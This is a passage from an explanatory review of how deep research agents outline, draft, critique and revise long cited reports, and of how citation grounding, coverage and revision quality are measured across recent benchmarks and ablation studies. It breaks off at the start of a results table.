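# Drafting, critiquing and revising long AI-written reports: when self-criticism makes them better grounded

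## What a grounded report is and how grounding is measured

A deep research agent is a system of one or more language models that searches the web, reads sources and writes a long cited report with little human help. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents, and several open-source versions exist. In tests for *DRACO* (2026), a Perplexity benchmark, the company's own agent took in nearly 780,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) for an average task and wrote fewer than 9,000. Most people wouldn't want to repeat that much reading, so they rely on the citations. A report is grounded to the extent that the sources it cites support its claims, where a claim is one checkable statement.

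Many claims in these reports fail that test. Developers have responded by splitting the writing into stages, including stages where a model criticises the draft and then revises it. Whether the extra stages appear to improve grounding, compared with writing the report once, depends a good deal on the measure, because some common measures can rise without the report getting any better.

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, describe how the open-source agent LangChain Open Deep Research works. A planner turns the question into a research brief. A supervisor splits the brief into subtasks and gives each to a researcher, a language model that searches the web and condenses what it finds. A reporter then writes the whole report from the researchers' output. The writer in such a system may never see the original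 pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines an agent whose writer works from one-page notes and a master list of links that the researchers verified. Each note numbers its sources separately, so source 3 in one note is a different page from source 3 in the next. The writer can garble a reference that a researcher had right, or repeat a researcher's mistake.

In single-pass generation, the baseline, the model writes the report once from the gathered evidence, with no later review. Designs with more stages mostly follow the order a human author would. The model outlines the report, sometimes assigning evidence to each section, then drafts the text in one go or section by section. A model then critiques the draft, either by rereading it with no new evidence, tool or outside feedback (unaided self-critique) or by comparing each claim with source text (evidence-based critique). In revision,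 a model edits parts of the draft or rewrites it completely.

### Truth, support and the choice of sources

A report can fail separately on whether its claims are true, whether the cited sources support them, and whether it found the right sources. A good score on one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a report states that a drug shortened hospital stays by 12% and cites a news article. The figure may be correct even though the article never mentions it. The article may give the figure but have it wrong, in which case the source supports a false claim. Or the figure may be right and the article may confirm it, but the report has missed a larger trial that found no effect.

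Some graders now judge a claim's citation separately from the claim itself. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a model gives two verdicts on each claim, one on whether the original citation supports it and one on whether it holds up on all the available evidence. Sources found later don't change the first verdict. The separation matters because a report can contain the right facts but cite them incorrectly. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) describes a test case in which all three models recovered all 27 of the facts that their reports should contain. But of the 189 citations each report needed, Gemini got 168 right and Qwen got 145.

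A system can also easily produce text that its citations support but that has little substance. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested a system that answers every question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but its answers covered little of what the questions asked for.

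### How citations fail

The most obvious failure is a missing citation, but even detecting one requires a rule for how much text a citation covers, because readers often can't tell. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) counted only the citations inside each sentence. A five-sentence paragraph with one link at its end has no missing citations under Onweller's rule and four under Liu's.

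A link in a report may also not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated dead links, whose pages once existed, from invented ones. They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy from any date. Some real pages were never archived, so they may have been counted as invented. Across ten models and agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025, between 5% and 18% of links failed, and between 3% and 13% looked invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which averaged 113 links per question, had the highest rates of both. All of GPT-4.1's failed links looked invented, but about two-thirds of those from OpenAI's agent had once been real, which suggests its search index was out of date.

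This problem is largely fixed in newer models. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in the first half of 2026. For every proprietary model, at least 94% of the links worked, and only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed.

Many citations still link to a working, relevant page that does not contain the claim. Onweller and colleagues checked whether each citation's link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the specific facts. A language model made the last two judgments. Among the proprietary models, 81% to 96% of citations were on topic, but only 39% to 77% passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 77%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% and GPT-5.4 48%. The check treats a closing citation as covering everything before it, which lowers the scores by including sentences the writer may never have meant it to support. It also passes claims that are merely consistent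 with the page, which raises the scores. The sample may be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes, because every model's success rate is a multiple of one in thirty.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (mostly searches) an agent could make. GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79% with two calls to 17% with 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the linked pages were still on topic. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. That is plausible, but an agent that has read more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

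A subtler version of this failure is overstating how much a source covers. The source may be real, relevant and easy to find, yet not have studied the question it is cited for. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied each of 120 research questions. Coders recorded how closely each answer claimed that a cited paper matched the question. A separate grader rated what the paper actually covered, without seeing the answer.

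A source can also give a sentence only partial support. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, and cites one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so the sentence is grounded. If either source were removed, half the sentence would have no support.

Finally, a citation can be superfluous, adding no support that the sentence didn't already have. Citation padding is adding such citations to make a text look better grounded than it is. A measure that checks only whether some cited source supports the sentence cannot detect it.

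### Scoring sentences and citations

Liu and colleagues measure grounding with citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by the sources attached to them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A response that cited every available source after each sentence would have high recall but low precision. In early 2023, human annotators applied both measures to four search engines that write their own answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%.

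Gao and colleagues automated the two measures soon afterwards. They used an entailment check, in which a trained model decides whether a passage implies a sentence. Write $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if the passages $P$ imply the sentence $s$, and 0 if they do not. A sentence $s$ with the set of citations $C$ has a recall of 1 if $C$ is not empty and $\phi(C, s) = 1$. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1,$$

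in other words if it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations manage without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The response's scores are averages, over sentences for recall and over citations for precision.

Suppose a sentence cites pages A, B and C, and B and C together imply it. A then scores 1 if it implies the sentence on its own, and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues deliberately allowed redundant citations like this to score 1, since human authors often cite more than they strictly need. A stricter variant in later work scores whole sentences and requires every citation to be necessary.

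The automated version misses partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with two claims, where one source supports both and another supports only the second claim. Gao's formula marks the second source as irrelevant, although a careful author might well have cited it. *ALiiCE* therefore splits the sentence into its separate claims before scoring.

Some papers use "citation recall" in a second sense, to mean the share of the sources a report should cite that it actually cites. "Source recall" is a less ambiguous name for this. A literature review that cites 12 of the 40 papers an expert would expect has a source recall of 30%, but its citation recall is 100% if those 12 papers fully support all its sentences. There are other labels too, such as the "citation accuracy" and "effective citation count" that *DeepResearch Bench* reports.

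### Scoring claims

Long reports pack several claims into a sentence, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, score claims instead. One model extracts them from the report along with any links attached. A model acting as judge then reads the cited pages and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or short of evidence. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{citation faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{cited claims}}$$

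$$\text{claim groundedness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Only a claim with a citation can count as supported. Groundedness is therefore faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that carry a citation.

If a report makes 20 claims, 15 of them cited and nine supported by the cited sources, its faithfulness is 9/15, or 60%, and its groundedness is 9/20, or 45%. Deleting the six cited claims that lack support leaves 14 claims, nine of them cited and supported. Faithfulness then rises to 100% and groundedness to 9/14, or 64%, even though the reader has learned nothing new.

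If an editor instead finds proper sources for three of the six unsupported claims and leaves the other three alone, the report scores 12/15 = 80% and 12/20 = 60%. Both scores are lower than with plain deletion, though the report has three more claims that a reader can check. Deletion is often right, since an unsupported claim may be false, but the scores are the same whether the deleted claims were fabrications or sound findings with the wrong link.

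### Rubrics and coverage

Something has to measure what the report contains. The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question, and coverage is how much of the content required by the rubric a report contains. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) is a set of research questions with 2,593 criteria, all of them written and reviewed by people. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) puts it at 101 tasks with 20 to 43 criteria each. A model does the grading. In Chen and colleagues' version the judge gives criterion $i$ a score $s_i$ of 0 if the content is absent, 0.5 if it is partly there and 1 if it is complete, and each criterion has a weight $w_i$ for its importance:

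$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Deleting six claims now has a cost, provided the rubric asked for what they contained.

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to first drafts from five agents in January 2026. Each cell below gives the percentages for coverage, faithfulness and groundedness, in that order.

| Agent | ResearchRubrics | Dr. Bench | ResearcherBench |
|---|---|---|---|
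| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 62.3 / 63.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 63.5 / 33.5 | 68.5 / 80.3 / 41.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 70.9 / 71.7 / 56.4 | 55.2 / 76.4 / 64.1 | 80.0 / 75.3 / 64.8 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 60.9 / 72.5 / 39.7 | 43.0 / 74.2 / 46.1 | 71.0 / 82.6 / 51.8 |
| DR Tulu | 60.7 / 64.7 / 46.3 | 42.8 / 63.4 / 49.2 | 67.5 / 79.0 / 62.1 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 58.5 / – / – | 39.4 / – / – | 68.4 / – / – |

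Tongyi has no citation scores because its developers did not train it to cite. None of these agents is close to the best systems of late 2026, and LangChain's agent ran on the small models GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu, an open-source agent, have similar faithfulness scores on ResearchRubrics (63.6% and 64.7%) but very different groundedness scores (28.8% and 46.3%). Dividing groundedness by faithfulness gives the approximate share of claims with a citation, about 45% for OpenAI's agent and 72% for DR Tulu. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over many reports. They imply that more than half of the claims from OpenAI's agent had no citation, while about one in six had a citation that failed. Some of the uncited claims may restate material cited elsewhere in the report. Even so, a reviewer who checked only the existing citations would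 miss most of the ungrounded claims.

Perplexity's lead on coverage means less than it appears to, because its reports averaged about 9,500 tokens, compared with 4,500 for the other agents, and the coverage score doesn't penalize length.

### The DRACO benchmark

*DRACO* contains 100 tasks from ten domains, among them finance, law and medicine. Perplexity took them from real requests to its research agent in September and October 2025, favouring ones where the user seemed unhappy with an answer, and had a model strip out personal details and widen the scope. Experts wrote the rubrics with some help from a model. An average task has 39 criteria on four axes: factual accuracy (about 20), breadth and depth of analysis (9), presentation (6) and citation quality (5). The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, with no half marks. Desirable content has a positive weight. Faults have a negative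 one, which goes as low as −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of all criteria met}}{\text{total weight of the positive criteria}},$$

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. There is also an unweighted pass rate, the share of criteria on which the report did the right thing, whether by including good content or by avoiding a fault.

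Nearly all the criteria on the factual accuracy axis name facts that the report should state, and fewer than one per task penalises an error. A report could therefore state every expected fact, make up many other claims, and lose few points. The citation axis mainly checks whether the report cites primary documents. Neither axis replaces checking the report's claims one by one.

The choice of judge also changes the scores a lot. Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, all for the same reports. The top four systems kept their order under all three judges, but some lower-ranked systems did not. OpenAI's o3 agent scored five points above Claude Opus 4.5 under Gemini and nine points below it under Sonnet. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same judge.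 For example, the leaderboard site Steel.dev lists 83.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, but comparing that with Perplexity's 70.5% would tell us little because the score comes from Anthropic's own test, with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge.

Comparisons within one study are safer. Sabharwal and colleagues ran three models inside the same LangChain agent on 50 of the DRACO tasks. First drafts scored 37.8% with GPT-4.1-mini, 44.8% with GPT-4.1 and 57.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so changing only the model raised the score by almost 20 points.

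### Scoring a revision

Two more measures describe what changes between drafts:

$$\text{incorporation rate} = \frac{\text{targeted or previously unmet criteria that the revision satisfies}}{\text{all targeted or previously unmet criteria}}$$

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{\text{previously met criteria that the revision makes worse}}{\text{all previously met criteria}}$$

For requests about content, Chen and colleagues compute incorporation over only the criteria that the feedback targeted. Sabharwal and colleagues compute it over every criterion the earlier draft failed to meet, which is a much harder test, so the two papers' incorporation rates are not comparable. Their definitions of break rate are more similar. Sabharwal and colleagues, who call it the "regression rate", count a criterion only when it goes from met to unmet, whereas Chen and colleagues also count partial losses, such as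 a drop from 1 to 0.5.

The incorporation rate and the break rate have different denominators, which can make a revision look better than it is. Suppose a draft meets 24 of 40 criteria. If a revision satisfies four of the 16 unmet criteria but breaks four of the 24 met ones, its incorporation rate is 25% and its break rate is about 17%, but the report still meets 24 criteria. Neither rate measures changes in the citations. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the agents made more than 90% of the content changes that the feedback asked for, but their citation faithfulness fell.

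## Outlining and assigning evidence to sections

An outline affects grounding as well as structure, because in most systems that write section by section it determines which sources each section's writer sees. A long report may draw on hundreds of sources, too many for a model to use well at once, so the system selects some for each writer, usually by comparing the sources with the section's heading or description. If the heading matches the wrong sources, or if no source covers it, the writer still has to fill the section.

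### Outlines fixed before drafting

Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, introduced STORM, a system that researches a topic from several perspectives. For an article on an Olympic opening ceremony, it might take the perspective of an event planner and ask about budgets and transport. One model asks the questions and another answers them from search results. STORM then drafts an outline from the topic alone, using what the model learned in training, and revises it based on the answers. STORM doesn't change the outline after that. For each section, it retrieves the collected sources whose text is most similar to the heading and subheadings.

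STORM therefore does some reading before it settles the outline, but the structure starts from what the model learned about the topic in training. This made sense with weaker models, since GPT-3.5's outlines matched a human-written article's headings better when it worked from memory (80%) than from a batch of search results (74%). GPT-4's outlines matched slightly better with search results (90%) than from memory (88%).

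Shao and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. Without the outline stage, GPT-4 wrote the whole article from the topic and the research conversations. The share of named entities in the human-written article that also appeared in the generated one fell from 14.1% to 7.4%, and the coverage rating fell from 4.88 to 4.37 out of 5. Shao and colleagues write that every metric got worse, but their results show organization rising slightly, from 4.82 to 4.87. Removing the outline also removed the separate retrieval for each section and probably made the article shorter, so the declines can't be attributed entirely to the missing outline. The experiment doesn't directly show how the outline affects grounding, because Shao and colleagues reported citation scores only for the full system (85% for both recall and precision).

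*AutoSurvey* (2024) applied a similar design to academic literature surveys. The system uses a short description of the topic to retrieve a large set of papers, then splits them into groups small enough for the model to read. It drafts an outline from each group, merges the outlines, and retrieves papers again for each section. The paper's baseline retrieves papers once and keeps writing until the text is long enough. *AutoSurvey* attributes the baseline's weak structure to its lack of an outline.

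The difference extends to citations. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reran both designs with GPT-4o-mini on 20 topics in *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow*. Citation recall was 0.39 for the baseline and 0.64 for AutoSurvey. AutoSurvey again had both an outline and fresh retrieval for each section, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. AutoSurvey's own ablations don't seem to either. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) prints its system's notes on the AutoSurvey paper, which mention two ablations. Removing retrieval made the citations much worse, and removing a reflection step slightly lowered the quality of the content.

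A fixed outline can also be too coarse. In a case study on reinforcement learning, *SurveyBench* (2025) compared AutoSurvey's outline with the finer one in a human-written survey. AutoSurvey's coarser structure often made the benchmark's quiz questions hard to answer from its text.

### An outline that grows with the reading

Zhang and colleagues' own system, IterSurvey, builds the outline while it reads. The outline starts empty and develops as follows:

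1. The system generates seed queries from the topic. For each query it retrieves a set of papers, along with the most relevant of their references.
2. It condenses each paper into a "paper card" listing the paper's contributions, methods and findings, and files the cards under the query that found them.
3. It takes one query and works through its cards in batches. After each batch, the model proposes a revised outline, which the system accepts only if it is similar enough to the current one.
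4. When no queries are left, the system checks whether it can stop. It needs to have consulted a minimum number of papers, and the model has to judge the outline complete. Reaching a maximum number of papers also ends the process.
5. If it can't stop yet, the model looks at the outline and the list of past queries, proposes new queries for aspects not yet covered, and returns to step 2.
6. At the end, the model reorganizes the outline for writing and adds standard parts such as an introduction and future directions. The system then relinks every paper it consulted to a section of the final outline.

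Let $O$ be the current outline, $q$ the active query and $B$ a batch of its cards. The model proposes a revision $O' = g(O, B, q)$. The system replaces $O$ with $O'$ if their similarity $s(O, O')$ is at least a fixed threshold $\tau$, and otherwise keeps $O$.

In the experiments, the system consulted 1,000 to 1,200 papers per survey and wrote at most eight sections. Each subsection's writer received the relinked cards, plus cards for up to 60 more papers retrieved for that subsection.

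The threshold stops one odd batch from overturning the whole structure. But it also blocks the big changes needed when new papers show that the outline is badly wrong, so the earliest papers may have too much influence on the final structure. Relinking helps somewhat, since a paper still gets a section even if the system rejected the change it prompted, though the section may not suit it very well.

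Zhang and colleagues tested the parts on five topics with GPT-4o-mini. They started from a one-shot, AutoSurvey-style outline that used abstracts instead of paper cards. Models rated coverage and structure out of 5.

| Version | Coverage | Structure | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot outline, abstracts | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent outline, abstracts | 4.46 | 4.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
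| Recurrent outline, paper cards | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The recurrent outline raised coverage by 0.46 and structure by 0.33, but citation recall fell from 0.67 to 0.59, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention. Perhaps a broader outline led the writer to make more claims than the abstracts could support. Paper cards then raised recall to 0.71, so the two changes together added only 0.04. The paper describes precision as maintained at 0.64, although it was 0.62 before the cards. With five topics and standard deviations of about 0.08 or 0.09, the fall and the rise in recall could each be partly due to chance. The ablation is decent evidence that growing the outline improves coverage and structure, but it provides no evidence that this alone improves grounding.

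IterSurvey may have a larger advantage on topics with no standard structure to copy. On eight topics with no published survey, its citation recall was 0.67, compared with 0.55 for AutoSurvey. The gap was smaller on the 20 established topics, where IterSurvey scored 0.70 and AutoSurvey 0.64. These tests compare whole systems, including IterSurvey's review stage, so the outline is only one possible explanation.

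### Assigning papers explicitly

DeepSurvey, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, takes structured notes on the full text of each paper, groups the papers by theme and compares the papers within each group. A model drafts an outline from the groups, revises it against the notes, and then uses the notes and comparisons to assign papers to each section. The writer of a subsection receives the whole outline, the subsection's description, the relevant comparisons and the notes on its assigned papers. After each paragraph, the system checks the citations against the assigned papers and has the paragraph rewritten if it finds an error.

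Yang and colleagues say that each writer depends only on its assigned papers, and that the smaller context reduces the risk of invention. But the drafting prompt in their appendix also supplies "other relevant papers" and lets the writer cite them.

The ablations removed one module at a time, with MiMo-V2-Flash as the judge. A citation counts as valid if the evaluation software can parse it and match it to a real paper.

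| Module removed | Content score (out of 10) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.64 | 0.728 | 0.681 | 100% |
| Source collector | 4.45 | 0.538 | 0.486 | 95% |
| Outline-driven writer | 6.89 | 0.531 | 0.485 | 15% |
| Full-text notes | 8.50 | 0.696 | 0.648 | 100% |
| Grouping and comparison | 8.37 | 0.724 | 0.690 | 100% |

The source collector finds papers by following citation links in both directions from an initial set. Replacing it with a lookup in a fixed database nearly halved the content score. A later version of the paper breaks the score down and shows relevance falling from 9.3 to 1.3, where a score of 1 means the survey is about a fundamentally different topic. The system still wrote an outline and assigned papers to its sections, but they were presumably the wrong papers.

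Removing the outline-driven writer reduced content less than removing the collector did, but only 15% of the citations were valid. Citation recall and precision were about the same in both cases, but these scores leave out invalid citations, so the true figures without the writer must be much worse. This version wrote directly from the retrieved papers, with neither an outline nor citation checks. The missing checks alone could explain many of the invalid citations, and no row in the table removes only the outline. The ablation does show that a good outline can't make up for bad retrieval.

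### Separating what the system knows from how it writes

In these systems, an outline often both organizes the report and records what the system has found so far, which the model uses to decide what to search for next. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tale of Two Graphs* that an outline is a poor record for this purpose. Their example is a report comparing the investors Buffett, Munger and Duan. A system working from the outline keeps searching for general material on Duan's philosophy. The headings don't show that it has never checked whether Duan emphasizes opportunity cost, so the comparison stays incomplete.

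Their system, DualGraph, keeps a knowledge graph alongside the outline. The nodes are people, concepts and other subjects, and each link records a relation between two of them, with identifiers for the supporting evidence. After each round of searching, the system extracts short pieces of evidence from the results and updates both the graph and the outline. It then checks the graph for relations with weak evidence and for missing relations that seem likely to matter. In the example, the graph would have nodes for Duan and for opportunity cost but no link between them, which would prompt a search. The outline supplies further queries, especially for sections that have no citations yet.

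Each section of the outline lists the identifiers of its evidence, and the system keeps them when it moves or rewrites the section. The process ends after five rounds, or earlier if a model scores the outline high enough on several criteria, including the quality of its evidence plan. The writer of each section then receives only the evidence listed for that section.

Shi and colleagues used DeepResearch Bench to compare the system with a version that had no knowledge graph. Effective citations are the average number of supported citations per report.

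| Model | Knowledge graph | Effective citations | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 76.3 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 | No | 66.1 | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 79.7 | 57.6% |

Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives a rough total number of citations for each report. With GPT-5, the knowledge graph increased this total from about 108 to 138, but only about 14 of the 30 extra citations (about 45%) were supported.

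Shi and colleagues mostly blame the benchmark's measure, which checks each citation separately and so can fail two sources that support a claim only in combination. They report that judging the sources jointly confirmed this. The explanation is reasonable, since the graph is designed to connect facts from different places, but a writer can also invent the connection. When the Wikipedia editors in Shao and colleagues' study preferred a simpler system's article to STORM's, they usually rated STORM's as less verifiable. The cause was often an unsupported link between separate facts, or between a fact and the topic, rather than a made-up fact.

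### Headings with no evidence behind them

A heading with no evidence assigned to it can lead the model to invent content, because the model has been told to write about the subject and has learned from training what such a section normally contains. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) describes STORM's section writer as drawing on both the retrieved references and the model's own knowledge, so that knowledge can fill in when the references run out.

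A section can end up without evidence in several ways. An outline drafted from memory may include a subject that the research never covers. IterSurvey adds standard sections, such as future directions, after it has built the outline from its reading. Relinking finds a section for every paper, so a section can still end up with no papers, although Zhang and colleagues say that it guarantees evidence for every section. Retrieval by similarity can also hide the problem, because a search for the 60 closest papers returns 60 papers even if none of them is about the section's subject. The writer can then cite real papers for claims that they don't support.

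In a sample outline in Yang and colleagues' appendix, at least seven of the 29 subsections have no papers assigned. Some, such as the one explaining how the survey is organized, hardly need any, but others clearly do. For example, the description of subsection 6.1 already includes a finding, that automated systems organize outlines and citations well but often produce shallow summaries, and the outline lists no papers to support it. The drafting prompt makes this worse by setting a minimum length and a minimum number of different papers to cite in every subsection, because a writer short of evidence can meet both by adding general statements and loosely related citations.

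The citation scores may not reveal this, because Yang and colleagues calculate recall only over claims that have a citation, which makes it closer to citation faithfulness. In a later test, DeepSurvey's surveys had 2,105 citations across 7,335 sentences, so at least 70% of the sentences had none. A subsection written mostly from memory could therefore go almost undetected. None of the ablations above measures how often empty headings lead to unsupported claims.

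If a section has no citations, the system can search again before writing it, as DualGraph does. If the search finds nothing, the system can delete the heading or merge it with another. DualGraph removes redundant sections and revises the outline as evidence comes in. Deletion isn't always right, though, because sometimes the reader needs to know that evidence is lacking.

Suppose a report on a new drug has a heading for long-term safety, but every trial found lasted 12 weeks. The writer could say that the search found no trial longer than 12 weeks. This is safer than saying that no such trial exists, which a limited search can't establish. Or the writer could report the side effects seen over 12 weeks and say that they may not predict what happens over several years. Both options require permission to write a short section with few citations. DeepSurvey's drafting prompt doesn't give that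 permission and has no instructions for a subsection without papers.

Chen and colleagues' measure of claim groundedness also discourages reporting gaps in the evidence. A statement that the search found nothing has no source to cite, so if the judge extracts it as a claim, it counts as unsupported. Deleting the sentence would then raise the report's score, but the reader would not know that the long-term evidence is missing.

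## Drafting sections separately

Once the outline is ready and each section has its sources, a model drafts each section, normally from that section's part of the outline and some evidence. Systems differ in how detailed the outline is, how much of each source the model sees, and whether it can read the sections already written.

*Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, DAS, that plans almost everything before the writer starts. DAS assigns papers to each subsection, then divides them among the planned paragraphs. A planning model reads structured records of those papers and lists the points each paragraph should make, with the papers that support each point. It must mark any unsupported point as having no citation. If a record lacks an essential detail, the planning model can look it up in the paper, at most once per paragraph and twice per section. The writer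 receives the section's aim, the paragraph's theme, the list of points, any passages from the lookup and the preceding paragraphs, but not the records.

The writer then mostly turns a list of claims into prose, which leaves it little room to invent things but also little chance of noticing an error in the list. Another model extracted the records from the papers, and when Xu and colleagues had models audit 20 records, four contained an unsupported or incorrect statement about the paper's results.

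### Parallel, sequential and batched writing

The fastest arrangement is to write all the sections at once, with no writer seeing another's text. DAS comes close to this by running four writing processes at a time, so each process is presumably given preceding paragraphs only from its own subsection. The model that reviews the drafts also reads one subsection at a time, so it checks for repetition between paragraphs but can't detect repetition or contradictions between subsections.

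Nomad (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026), a system that explores a collection of documents for findings worth reporting, writes a report's sections in order. Each section's writer receives the outline, the text so far and a "throughline", a statement of the report's overall argument. It also receives the section's title, its description and a note on how the section advances the argument. The writer can leave out a planned chart, as it did in a report on jobs in health care when the research hadn't produced enough figures to plot automation risk by sector.

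Writing sections in order makes repetition easier to avoid, but the input grows with each section. Jia and colleagues say that their report writer works with extremely large contexts, where models often follow instructions less well, and that missing and invented citations still occur. Nomad therefore has a second pass to repair the citations. The paper's ablations vary the models that explore and verify and the module that proposes hypotheses, but they don't compare writing in order with writing in parallel.

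An error can also spread from one section to the next, since a later writer may treat an unsupported figure in the earlier text as established. Nomad's own measure of numerical accuracy would partly miss this, because it doesn't count a number as ungrounded if the number appears in the report's citations or in an earlier section. The rule is meant to avoid penalizing reports that repeat a figure without citing it again, but it also misses unsupported figures when a later section repeats them.

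Chen and Bao (2026), in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, use an arrangement between these two. Their system updates old reports as new information appears, and its prompt tells a writing agent to produce one to three chapters per round:

1. The agent requests a fresh bundle of evidence for each chapter in the round.
2. It compares the plan and the evidence with the chapters already written, records any conflict, and changes the outline if necessary.
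3. It selects and ranks the evidence, then writes the chapters.
4. It checks them for claims that the evidence doesn't support, contradictions with earlier chapters, and departures from the outline.

The prompt encourages the agent to write chapters in parallel after checking how they depend on one another. This differs from using separate writers because one agent writes every chapter and should still have the earlier ones in its context.

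Chen and Bao also avoid the garbled references that can result when each note numbers its own sources. Each fact in the evidence has a marker that is unique across the report. The agent copies the marker next to the claim, and software converts the markers to numbers when it assembles the report. But the agent can still put a valid marker on the wrong claim.

It is unclear how much the checks in each round achieve, because the agent checks its own chapters and Chen and Bao didn't run an ablation of the checks. They measured the quality of the reports, their similarity to the previous version and the cost, but not whether the sources support the claims.

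### Coherence and closeness to the evidence

The main argument for giving each section its own writer is that each writer has less to read, and so should be less likely to cite the wrong source for a claim.

The disadvantage is that nobody is writing the report as a whole. Suppose two sections of a report on heat pumps both use the term "coefficient of performance". One writer defines it under laboratory conditions and the other as an average over a winter, so they give different figures for the same model of pump. Checking every claim against its source would find no error, but a reader who compares the two sections will think one of them is wrong.

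Xu and colleagues compared AutoSurvey, which retrieves papers separately for each section, with a simple baseline that writes the whole survey from 300 paper records. Both systems used Qwen3.5-397B. On 21 computer science topics, a model judge gave both 4.00 out of 5 for citation support, but AutoSurvey scored lower on overall organization (3.10 against 4.10) and on how well the argument progresses (3.14 against 3.81).

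But the two systems drew on different collections of papers, and AutoSurvey's surveys averaged 112 pages while the baseline's averaged about 14. A 112-page survey is much harder to keep coherent. Supporting every claim in it is also harder, so AutoSurvey may deserve credit for matching the baseline's score for citation support. Three human experts, ranking the surveys without knowing which system wrote them, preferred AutoSurvey's on 15 of the 21 topics.

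An ablation of DAS comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing up the writing. Xu and colleagues removed "hierarchical drafting", the planning of paragraphs and individual points, so the model wrote each subsection in one pass with the same aim and candidate papers. The scores below are averages over 30 topics.

| Criterion (out of 5) | Full DAS | Without hierarchical drafting |
|---|---|---|
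| Paragraphs serve the section's aim | 4.27 | 4.47 |
| Argument progresses | 4.13 | 4.40 |
| Technical specificity | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| Papers combined within paragraphs | 4.17 | 4.10 |
| Citation balance | 3.37 | 3.07 |
| Citation support | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The text flowed better without the detailed plan, presumably because the model could develop an argument over a whole subsection instead of working through a list. But it scored worse on citation balance, which measures whether citations are spread sensibly over the papers and sections, without relying heavily on a few papers or repeatedly citing the same group. A model without such a plan seems to return to the same sources more often.

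These differences are small. The judge gives whole-number scores, so a fall of 0.30 over 30 topics could be nine surveys losing one point each. A second judge, Kimi K2.6, scored three complete systems but not the ablations. Its average scores differed from the first judge's by a mean of 0.63 points, twice the largest difference in the table. The citation support score stayed between 4.00 and 4.03 in all six ablations, which suggests that it is too coarse to detect moderate changes in grounding. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that fine-grained planning makes the prose worse, and it doesn't settle whether such planning helps grounding.

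### How much of each source the writer sees

A section writer usually works from extracts or summaries, and the system's designer chooses how long they are. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how that length affects citation faithfulness. It used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, as the section writer.

The experiment had 63 tasks, each based on a research paper from 2025. The model received the paper's title and abstract as a question and had to answer with a short cited report. The original paper's citations, about 18 per task, served as the "gold" sources. All of them were in a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, so a search could in principle find every one.

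Chaganti gave the model either the gold papers or the results of a search of the collection, and included only the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. Each of the eight combinations produced 63 reports. Chaganti then used a small entailment model to check whether each cited source supported its claim, and checked the same claims with a second model, HHEM-2.1-Open.

| Sources | Characters shown | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, second judge | Source recall |
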